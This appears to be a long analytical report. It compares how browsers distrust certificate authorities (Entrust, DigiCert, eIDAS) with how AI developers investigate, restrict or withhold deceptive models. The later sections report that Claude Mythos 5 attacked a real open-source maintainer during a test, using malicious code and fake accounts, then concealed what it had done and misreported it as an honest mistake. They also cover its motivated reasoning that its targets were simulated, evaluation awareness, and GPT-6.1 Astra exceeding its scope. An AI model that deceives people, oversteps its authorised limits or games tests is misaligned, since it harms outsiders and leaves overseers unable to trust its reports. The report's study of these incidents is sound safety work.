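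The law's preamble adds that such measures are for exceptional circumstances and should be necessary and proportionate. Article 45a sets no deadline for the investigation and gives the browser maker no specific way to contest the result. The supervisory body also grants qualified status, so it may have to judge a CA that it approved.

Supporters of the law argued that CAs had no recourse against browser makers, some of which also issue certificates and so compete with them. DarkMatter's appeal suggests that this complaint had some basis. Browser makers and researchers objected mainly to the remedy. Mozilla (2023), the open-source security foundation OpenSSF (2023) and other technology organisations warned in a joint letter that the articles were imprecise and likely to weaken the security of the whole internet. ESD (2023), a group that backed the law, replied that critics had raised the same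 points many times since 2021 and that Mozilla was the only browser maker to sign. The second point bears on how much support the letter had among browser makers, not on whether it was correct.

*How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?*, a page from the Last Chance for eIDAS campaign, warned that the law could force browsers to accept a malicious CA, which could then intercept traffic to any website. Supporters answered that a browser could recognise a qualified certificate as proof of identity without adding its issuer to the root store. Security researchers replied that website certificates at the time used the same key to identify the server and to set up the encrypted connection. If a browser had to accept the identity, it would in practice have to accept the connection too.

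While lawmakers were still negotiating, campaigners quoted in TechRadar's *The EU's quest to fix the internet* also raised concerns about speed. They said that an attack can be over in less than a day, and asked for a security exemption for root stores. The final law partly meets this concern, because a browser maker can act before it notifies anyone. Researchers still worried that a supervisory body might later side with a CA for reasons of national security.

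According to the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the Commission's draft technical rules for these certificates stated that the duty to recognise them did not affect browser makers' freedom to protect web traffic as they thought best. The preamble to the 2024 law contains a similar assurance. But researchers had pointed out that a preamble cannot override the articles, and the articles limit what browser makers may do.

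Bitkom's *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025), a submission by the German digital industry association, argued that qualified CAs should not have to join browsers' root programs. Termont and Esteves (2026), in *OpenID for European Digital Identity*, criticised the wider system of official trusted lists, which they thought made market access depend on economic and political incentives and left room for government abuse. The Commission adopted its technical standards in December 2025, and they apply from 6 January 2027, according to the online edition *eIDAS*.

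The procedure would suit a case like DigiNotar's, in which browser makers knew of a breach and a fraudulent certificate. They could have blocked DigiNotar first and notified the authorities afterwards. DarkMatter and TrustCor would have been much harder to exclude if they had been qualified CAs. Mozilla's concerns were about the people behind them, and it could not show that either CA had suffered a security breach or issued a certificate used in an attack. Mozilla would probably have had to persuade a supervisory body to withdraw their status first.

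## Entrust and DigiCert, 2024: repeated failures and customers who could not switch

Entrust, an American company with more than twenty years in the certificate business, lost the trust of the main browser makers in 2024. Google and Mozilla acted because Entrust kept breaking rules, was slow to revoke faulty certificates and did not keep its promises to improve. No attack had prompted the decision, and nobody had proved that the company lied. A month after Google's announcement, another CA, DigiCert, had to revoke more than 83,000 certificates within a day. Many of its customers could not replace theirs in time, and one obtained a court order to stop the revocation.

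### A missing link in 26,668 certificates

In March 2024 Ryan Dickson of Google's root program alerted Entrust that its extended-validation certificates lacked a required web link to its practice statement, the public document in which a CA describes how it works. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), a list of the company's recent incidents, reports about 26,668 faulty certificates. Entrust saw no security impact in the missing link, but the rules required it to revoke the certificates within five days. It decided not to revoke them and continued issuing more.

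Entrust argued in Mozilla's bug tracker that two sets of industry rules conflicted and that revocation would have an unnecessarily big impact on customers, and it proposed changing the rule. By then it had found 24,819 faulty certificates, and it acknowledged that the number would keep growing. After heavy criticism it stopped issuing the certificates and began to revoke them, but by 1 May it had revoked only about 55%.

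Meanwhile, other faults came to light. Entrust had left an identifier out of 1,963 certificates in September 2023, restored it eleven days later, and taken six months to update its practice statement. When a misplaced passage in that statement put another 6,008 certificates in breach, Entrust corrected the text but did not replace the certificates. It had a reasonable argument, since the replacements would have been almost identical, but the rules made no exception for that either.

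Other CAs also missed revocation deadlines, but Entrust's history set it apart. In May 2024, Ben Wilson told the CA/Browser Forum about many recent delays beyond the five-day limit (*Revocation Timelines*, 2024).

### The promises of 2020

In 2020 Entrust had signed certificates with a different hash function from the one Mozilla required. It first planned to let them expire, but revoked them in response to criticism. It also made seven commitments, the first of which was never to decide against revocation again. The others included meeting the deadlines, recommending automatic certificate management to customers and testing new certificates better.

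Mozilla reminded Entrust of this history in May 2024. It described the latest faults as "relatively minor initially" but said that Entrust's poor response had made them much worse. It asked Entrust for a report with measurable targets by 7 June. The report repeated several of the old commitments in similar words. A participant in Mozilla's forum asked why Entrust was only now planning to teach customers about revocation, four years after it had promised to inform them. Participants also discussed Entrust's extra charge for automation, which one of them, Watson Ladd, could not reconcile with four years of assurances that Entrust was helping its customers to automate.

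### Google's judgement on six years of conduct

Google announced its decision on 27 June. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) listed nine kinds of failure. Entrust had broken the Baseline Requirements many times, in some cases wilfully. Its incident reports were late and often incomplete, it had not shown that it understood the causes, and it often blamed others. Google based the decision on the "collective impact" of these failures and on more than six years of similar responses. Google had read Entrust's report and a revised version, and found no convincing evidence of change in either.

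The missing link mattered mainly as evidence of how Entrust would handle a more dangerous fault. A CA that argues over harmless errors may well be slow to deal with a harmful one. The broken promises were stronger evidence than the number of errors, because a CA that issues more certificates will tend to make more errors however carefully it works. Google also did not need to prove a motive, which Mozilla had tried to do with WoSign. But Google had never said how many broken promises were too many, so no CA could know when it was close to removal.

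An AI developer could reason similarly about a model that keeps misreporting its work after repeated retraining. The pattern might justify restricting the model even if nobody could show that any single false report was deliberate.

Entrust's chief executive largely accepted the facts. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) wrote that Entrust had misread the rules and then given customers delays the rules did not allow, and conceded that its past commitments could have helped prevent the incidents "if fully implemented". Entrust had since moved its compliance staff into a larger department and set up two boards to review changes. Mozilla followed Google on 31 July. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Ben Wilson (2024) found the new commitments not meaningfully different from the ones Entrust had broken.

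### A cut-off that spares existing certificates

Chrome accepts or rejects an Entrust certificate based on the date of its earliest SCT, a timestamp from a public log. If that date is 11 November 2024 or earlier, the certificate works until it expires, which could be as late as December 2025 because certificates could then last 398 days. If the date is later, Chrome shows an error page. Entrust could not have avoided the cutoff by backdating certificates, because the log sets the date of the SCT.

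CLOSURE's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) notes that distrust used to take longer and cause more trouble the larger the CA was. Symantec's customers had to replace working certificates over more than a year, whereas Entrust's customers only had to switch CAs at their next renewal. They could also buy one last Entrust certificate before the deadline, though Google pointed out that this would only postpone the switch. Letting existing certificates run until they expire leaves any undiscovered bad ones in use for up to 398 days, so this method suits a careless CA better than one whose keys an intruder may have used.

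Google allowed companies to override the cut-off. Since Chrome 127, a company that manually installs Entrust's root on its own computers can keep using new Entrust certificates there, for example on an internal network. Google also provided a switch to simulate the cut-off, so site owners could see the effect beforehand. It first planned the cut-off for the end of October, then moved it to coincide with the release of Chrome 131.

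The other browser makers chose different dates. Apple's was 15 November, according to DigiCert, which was selling replacement certificates to Entrust's customers. Mozilla chose 30 November, and Microsoft later chose April 2025. Mike Shaver, a participant in Mozilla's forum, asked why Mozilla had not used Google's date, since a site owner who tested in only one browser might wrongly conclude that the site worked in all.

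Firefox still relied on the start date the CA put in each certificate, as it had with WoSign. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, called Mozilla's threat to punish backdating "pretty meaningless". Firefox did not yet require logging, so nobody was likely to find a backdated certificate or be able to prove when the CA had issued it. Ayer proposed that Firefox instead reject any Entrust certificate that expired after 2 January 2026, when the last permitted certificates would expire. Backdating would then gain a CA nothing, because a certificate issued late would have to expire by the same date as the others. Nobody had accused Entrust of falsifying dates, however, so relying on the CA's dates was less of a problem than it had been with WoSign.

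Software other than browsers was a bigger practical problem. Many programs use a copy of Mozilla's list of roots, and most copies leave out the cut-off dates. Ayer found that most such programs would keep accepting all Entrust certificates, including new ones, while some would reject even the old ones that Mozilla intended to keep trusting. He advised site owners to replace their certificates before 30 November if such programs connected to their servers.

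Google had told Entrust it might regain trust if it made real changes. In the meantime, Entrust arranged to sell certificates from another CA, SSL.com. Entrust would vet the applicants, and SSL.com would check that they controlled their web addresses, issue the certificates and revoke them when necessary. Mozilla supported the plan, which resembled the managed role it had offered DigitalTrust. But in January 2025, Entrust announced that it had sold its public certificate business to the CA Sectigo (Entrust, 2025). Sectigo (2025) reported in September that it had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system. Entrust kept its other security products, including private certificates for companies' internal use.

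### DigiCert's missing underscore

DigiCert's error in July 2024 was potentially much more dangerous than Entrust's missing link. It affected one of the ways applicants can prove they control a web address. DigiCert gave the applicant a random value, and the applicant created a subdomain with that value as its name. The rules required an underscore in front of the value, but one of DigiCert's two checking systems had not always added it since a redesign that began in 2019.

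The underscore matters because some services let anyone register a subdomain under the service's domain. Without it, an attacker could ask DigiCert for a certificate for the whole domain, register the random value as a subdomain, and pass the check. When the underscore is required, these services can prevent the attack by refusing names that begin with one. DigiCert told the public that the only risk was a random value matching an existing name, which was practically impossible. A Bugzilla participant pointed out the underscore's real purpose and said DigiCert's statement understated the danger.

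Rowley reported in *DigiCert: Random value in CNAME without underscore prefix* that 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers were affected. The number was probably too high, because DigiCert had not recorded which checks included an underscore and had to count them all. DigiCert had 24 hours to revoke the certificates and said on 29 July that it expected no delay.

Customers then began to ask for more time, including operators of telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare systems. DigiCert (2024) said that some could not replace all their certificates without interrupting critical services. Other customers had missed the warning or mistaken the email for a scam. DigiCert asked the root programs what to do. Google answered that it had no authority to grant exceptions, that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that it would not impose a sanction for this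 delay alone. This left DigiCert responsible for the decision and any harm it caused.

On the evening of 30 July, DigiCert extended the deadline to as much as five days. It meant to reserve the extra time for exceptional cases, but it had refused every request until then, so it had no record of which customers had a good reason. *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322* (Rowley, 2024) says that reviewing the reasons overwhelmed the staff, who gave everyone until 3 August except customers who had already finished. DigiCert thought that most of the customers who got the extra time probably did not qualify for it. It revoked the last of the website certificates on 3 August.

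DigiCert kept its place in Chrome, although it had missed a stricter deadline than Entrust over a more serious fault. The difference in their conduct explains much of this. DigiCert accepted from the start that it had to revoke the certificates and did so within five days, whereas Entrust first refused and still had almost half of its certificates left to revoke on 1 May. DigiCert's size may also have helped, because Google weighs a CA's usefulness against its risk. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) estimates that DigiCert was the second-largest issuer of web certificates.

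### The Alegeus restraining order

Alegeus Technologies runs a payment system for health benefits, which hundreds of client companies use under their own names. Its contracts generally required it to give those clients much more than 24 hours' notice before changing certificates. On 30 July it sued DigiCert for breach of contract in a federal court in Utah and asked for a temporary restraining order, which forbids an action until the court can consider the matter fully. The court granted the order about 20 hours after DigiCert had sent its notices. According to Heise's *DigiCert*, the order postponed the replacement of Alegeus's certificates by up to seven days.

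A court can grant a temporary restraining order after hearing only one side. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (CA/Browser Forum, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting in Tokyo, covers the four requirements for such an order and some answers the court might have heard.

| Requirement | Alegeus's argument | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irreparable harm without an order | People would lose access to healthcare accounts, and Alegeus would face penalties and lawsuits | Alegeus had itself promised its clients long notice periods |
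| A good chance of winning the case | DigiCert had a contract to supply valid certificates | Customers must accept that a CA can revoke at once when the rules require it |
| More harm to Alegeus than to DigiCert | DigiCert had caused the problem and would lose nothing by waiting | DigiCert risked punishment by the root programs |
| Benefit to the public | Millions of consumers would suffer, and seven days hardly mattered | The public relies on certificates and on the security rules behind them |

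DigiCert's position under the contract was less clear than the second answer suggests. Its standard customer agreement let it revoke certificates without notice when industry rules required it. But Alegeus relied on a separate master agreement, which described itself as the entire agreement between the two companies and apparently did not cover revocation. The court also had not received all the contract documents.

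A reader of *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* asked what danger remained, since the lawsuit showed that Alegeus had wanted the certificates. This is a good argument for leniency towards Alegeus, provided that it had checked that every certificate on the list was its own. The CA/Browser Forum's members were more worried about precedent. One slide, headed "An existential threat", quotes a warning that customers might use such court orders in large numbers to escape security rules. If a court delayed the revocation of a certificate that an attacker had obtained, website visitors who had no part in the case would be at risk.

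Critics also asked why DigiCert had not gone straight back to the court with the missing contract terms. DigiCert pointed to its public filing and said its lawyers would not let it say more. DigiCert and Alegeus settled within days, and DigiCert revoked Alegeus's certificates by 3 August, along with all the others. Another critic thought DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling anyone, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. Doing so would also have cut off the healthcare and telecommunications services without warning.

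In *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, a discussion that began with Ladd (2024), Matt Palmer called for CAs to rewrite their contracts so that courts would reject such requests. A business that depends on an AI model could seek a similar order against a developer who tried to withdraw the model at a day's notice, and the outcome might also depend on the wording of the contract.

### Planning and rehearsing mass revocation

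Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* describes a new policy, in effect from 15 March 2025, that requires CAs to oblige customers by contract to cooperate with revocation deadlines. CAs must also warn customers not to use public certificates in systems that cannot tolerate quick revocation.

The same policy requires each CA to have a plan for revoking large numbers of certificates quickly, test it regularly and have an outside assessor examine it. During the debate on the policy, Mozilla considered making CAs revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates as a test, but dropped the idea. One reply in *MRSP 3.0* had objected that these would be working certificates, and that customers had agreed to revocation for security or compliance reasons but not for a test.

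The CA/Browser Forum then added mass-revocation planning to the Baseline Requirements through *Ballot SC-089* (2025), which passed in July with 29 CAs in favour and none against. Entrust, which had already sold its business, abstained. Each plan must cover what would trigger it, who would do what, and how the CA would contact its customers. CAs must test their plans every year and learn from the results. Since 1 December 2025, their practice statements have had to confirm that they have a plan.

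These plans address DigiCert's own problems, such as warnings that customers missed, but can do less about a hospital that installs its certificates by hand. DigiCert gave the lack of automation as the main reason for the delay. Its only listed remedy was to support ACME Renewal Information, a standard that lets a CA tell a customer's software to renew early. Participants in Bugzilla replied that this would not help the many customers who had no such software. DigiCert also found that some customers with automation still could not finish within a day. The random test would have shown whether customers could replace their certificates, which is hard to learn from a rehearsal that does not affect them.

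### Distrust in 2025 and 2026

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) gives the reason as "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year". Chrome 139 and later versions refuse certificates from these roots if their earliest signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is later than 31 July 2025. In Focus Taiwan's *Google Chrome to distrust newer Chunghwa Telecom digital certificates* (2025), Chunghwa said the decision had nothing to do with any cybersecurity problem.

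Google therefore treated Entrust as a precedent and moved faster than it had in that case. It cited one year of conduct, compared with six for Entrust, and gave about two months' notice instead of more than four. An SCT cut-off makes the faster pace easier to justify because existing certificates keep working, but customers still had less time to find another CA.

In 2026 Google used the same kind of cut-off to enforce a rule that CAs must issue website certificates from roots that serve no other purpose. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* told customers that Chrome would drop three of its roots on 1 July for this reason, and that certificates issued before then would work until they expired. Another CA, Firmaprofesional, reported that seven of its CA certificates broke the rule. It accepted a cut-off of 30 September and did not ask for an exemption.

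### Sanctions between full trust and none

Google and Mozilla had criticised Entrust in 2020 and then left it free to issue certificates as before until 2024. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, an essay by a former engineer at a CA, argues that this is a general fault of the system. A CA that fails to revoke on time has to file another incident report, and usually nothing else happens to it. The essay proposes three restrictions that a root program could impose early and lift once the CA improves:

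- The root program could shorten the maximum life of the CA's new certificates in steps, from 398 days to 180, 90, 30 and finally 10.
- It could bar the CA from issuing extended-validation certificates, which CAs have found especially hard to replace after an incident.
- It could confine the CA to less important parts of the web, for instance by excluding addresses that end in .com, .net or .org.

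The essay overstates the problem by describing trust as all or nothing. Google made Symantec log all its new certificates for about a year before deciding to remove it, and Microsoft restricts government CAs to their own countries' domains. The essay also says that root programs would probably remove a CA only for malice, but they removed Entrust, Chunghwa and Netlock for other reasons. Still, root programs have seldom used partial measures against slow revocation, which was Entrust's main failing.

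Shorter certificate lifetimes would address that failing best. If Entrust's certificates had lasted only 10 days, all the faulty ones would have expired within 10 days after it stopped issuing them, whether or not it revoked any. But customers who install certificates by hand would have to do so about once a week, and many would leave for another CA. A ban on extended-validation certificates would have prevented the largest of Entrust's 2024 incidents with less disruption, since its customers could still have bought ordinary certificates. Barring a large commercial CA from issuing certificates for .com domains would be almost as severe as distrusting it, and would not speed up revocation for other domains. Google nevertheless warned Chunghwa and Netlock that it might limit the domains they could issue for if they broke its rules again before their roots left the store.

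## Claude Mythos 5, 2026: investigating a deceptive model

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models for dangerous abilities. The model sent the project malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, the developer who approves changes, to accept it. AISI knew what had happened because it had transcripts of the model's actions and of the reasoning it wrote along the way, whereas Mozilla had to work out what WoSign had done from certificates and company registers. It was much harder to establish why Mythos 5 had acted this way and whether newer models would do the same.

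### The test and the attack

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access and switched off their developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block dangerous actions, to measure the most they could do. It did not tell them to stay off the internet or leave outsiders alone.

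In 10 of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5.

In the most serious run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. When those failed, it chose a GitHub project as a way into the simulated network without properly checking that the two were connected. The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. It told a reviewer that the problem was an "honest mistake", appeared to correct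 it, and tried to add malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. They caught it through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test itself as it ran.

AISI accepted part of the blame because its instructions in some runs had mistakenly prohibited the model from using a network it needed. In seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with this error, the model tried to use the network anyway. But the error cannot explain all of the behavior, since agents in other runs acted against outsiders even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

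### Replaying the attack with different facts

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were simulated. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. On the day AISI first disclosed the incident, its researchers did not know to what extent the model had believed the situation was a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October.

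Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account of AISI's work in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When the record of its work on a long task gets too long, a model writes a summary and continues from that. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.

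Starting from each edited summary, they let the model continue the task, with a simulator in place of the internet so that nothing could reach a real person. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing was allowed and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four of the added details, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The investigators then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still continued in three of 25.

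This is strong evidence against an honest mistake, because the extra information corrected the model's answers but not its actions. Mozilla could not have tested WoSign's explanations this way, since nobody can rerun a company's decision with one fact changed. A weakness of the method is that the replays were simulated, and a model that noticed this might have acted differently than it would with a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this did not affect their main findings about Mythos 5.

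Other models also showed a gap between their answers and their conduct. Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the investigators simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still showed a clear gap.

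The investigators also examined Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered plainly invalid. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Another was that dates in 2026 were a sign of an artificial world, although Mythos 5 came into use in June 2026.

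All these bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that merely reasoned poorly should sometimes have erred in the other direction. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer such arguments, so lack of ability does not explain the pattern. The investigators called it "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depended on what would let it finish the task.

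### Anthropic's investigation

Anthropic studied the main transcript and the other eight Mythos 5 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic described the use of fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic judged the case about as serious as one it had already investigated, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library during a different test and fifteen real systems installed it.

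Anthropic published its findings on the earlier case in September, along with three incidents involving other models. It replayed the transcript with altered evidence, as AISI did later. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. When Anthropic questioned the model about harm, the model admitted more if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity directly, gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state,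 or inconsistent with it.

In July Anthropic said the models in these incidents appeared to attack because they believed their targets were part of a simulation. It retracted this in September and regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The Dutch government made a similar mistake in 2011, when it repeated DigiNotar's own assurance that its government certificates were safe.

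### Deception without proof of scheming

Mythos 5 clearly deceived the maintainer, and it tried to conceal what it had done when challenged. Scheming would also require a hidden aim that its developers or users would reject, and there is little evidence of one. AISI concluded that the model was trying to solve the challenge it had been set, and that the deception was a by-product. The model also wrote out its plans in reasoning that AISI could read. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents and found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

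The strongest reason for doubt is the motivated reasoning. Anthropic found that an AI overseer that read the model's reasoning would have missed the earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's text persuaded the overseer that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. A model's reasoning can therefore hide misconduct from its developer even if the model is not trying to hide anything. The weak readings of Mythos 5's internal state are not enough to show that it meant to mislead the overseer.

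Withdrawing models only for proven scheming would be a poor rule, and it would leave Mythos 5 in use. The maintainer was in the same danger whether the model was lying about being in a simulation or had convinced itself that it was. Google removed Entrust for a pattern of conduct without proving a motive. The replays give a similar basis for restricting Mythos 5, because they show that the model kept attacking after being given the correct facts.

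### How newer models compared

To find out whether the incident was isolated, AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. It ran each challenge two to five times per model and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
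|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered any code, mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so it might behave worse where an attack was easier. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

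Mythos 5.1, the first successor to Mythos 5, did far better on this test than on others, with a rate of 0.3%, or one run in 300. In AISI's replays of the original incident, however, it often continued the attack. Anthropic also tested it on a simulated version of the incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

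These tests tempted the models in different ways. The replays began with an attack already under way, and XenoSpectrum reports that models which recognised the harm early attacked less, but that they almost never stopped once they had begun. The problem would look nearly solved if a developer published only the 0.3% figure, and only partly fixed if it published only the 30% figure. Anyone deciding whether to trust Mythos 5.1 would need to know which test most resembled their own use of it.

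### Where AISI and Anthropic disagree

Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared, and that its reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped its newer models do better. It had found in September that more training of this kind reduced biased reasoning on a test that the model had not trained on. However, AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested.

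AISI had some grounds for this. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right, and the published rates cannot separate them.

AISI and Anthropic also explained the origin of the problem differently. AISI suspected that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. This suggested to the company that training was not directly rewarding such reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause. AISI could not check this because it lacked detailed information about the training.

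METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed some of Anthropic's claims in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was limited because it relied solely on Anthropic's August report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although the company removed nothing. A separate agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for its inquiry into the four earlier incidents. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

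### What happened to Mythos 5

AISI quickly cut off internal access to its most capable models, told GitHub and other affected parties, and worked with GitHub to remove what the model had left behind. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it also paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of them around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

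Anthropic's response focused on how it trains and tests models. It strengthened its monitoring, added tests for the kind of behaviour seen in these incidents, and set conditions for partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Neither AISI's incident report nor its October investigation mentions a withdrawal of Mythos 5, a new limit on its use or a warning to customers.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Mythos 5 was never an ordinary product. Anthropic offered it by invitation to organisations doing defensive security work, without the safety filters built into its public model, Fable 5. These customers were therefore closer to AISI's test conditions than the public was. This weakened the case for leaving the model in use, which was that it had misbehaved with its safeguards off and that Anthropic thought such conduct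 unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. Customers could read about the incident when AISI disclosed it on 4 August, but they had good reason to expect a direct warning and advice about unsupervised internet access.

### Mythos 5.2 and the question of readmission

WoSign could return to Firefox only with new roots and after outside audits. The successors to Mythos 5 faced no comparable conditions because nobody had formally withdrawn that model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 by early September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI included the model in its October comparison, after customers already had it.

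Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found in its own investigations that Mythos 5.2 and the public model Fable 5.2 were the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Anthropic has acknowledged that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, affects the company's confidence in a model's safety.

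Recognising a test is not misconduct. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test, but should behave as though the consequences may be real. Outsiders cannot tell from good test behaviour alone whether the model would act the same way if it did not suspect a test. Monitoring in real use may not fully make up for this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

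Anthropic's own measurements suggest that the suspicion affects the model's behavior. cheema notes that the company used interpretability tools to look for cases where a model internally treated a situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. It found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without one, nobody can say how far good test results for Mythos 5.2 would carry over to real work.

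### Whether retraining restores trust

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had met the same difficulty in 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written principles against covert action before acting. Covert actions included secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly in a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training.

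Schoen and colleagues also examined the effect that cheema found missing from Anthropic's results. The models acted covertly less often when they treated the situation as a test in their reasoning, and more often when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from greater awareness of testing. They did not study a model that already had hidden aims and was trying to protect them. A developer would worry about this case most after finding real scheming, and training such a model might only teach it to hide better.

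Retraining can clearly reduce misconduct, which fell substantially in both OpenAI models. But it gives weaker grounds for restoring trust, because the evidence of improvement comes mainly from tests that the model may recognise. A record of the model's conduct in ordinary work would be better evidence, provided it was kept outside the model's control, as SCTs are kept outside a CA's control.

Misconduct in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are not. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal use of its own models, and they therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. On that view, Mythos 5's conduct in the replays counts against it, and a clean result from Mythos 5.2 is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test.

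The number of tests also limits what a clean record can show. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in AISI's 300 runs. Even if those runs were independent and the model did not suspect a test, they would support 95% confidence only that the true rate in such situations was below about 1%. Establishing a rate below one in a thousand at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 clean runs. A developer could collect that many more easily from supervised work than from purpose-built tests, provided that people checked the model's important actions in the meantime.

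## GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026, and the rules for withholding or withdrawing a model

Mythos 5 already had customers when AISI caught it attacking outsiders, but OpenAI found deception in its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before it went on sale, and cancelled the release in September 2026. No customer lost anything, so the decision was closer to Mozilla's refusal of new roots from DarkMatter than to the removal of a CA that websites relied on. Developers' published rules also cover holding a model back in more detail than withdrawing one that people already use.

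### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and the other of how it reported its actions.

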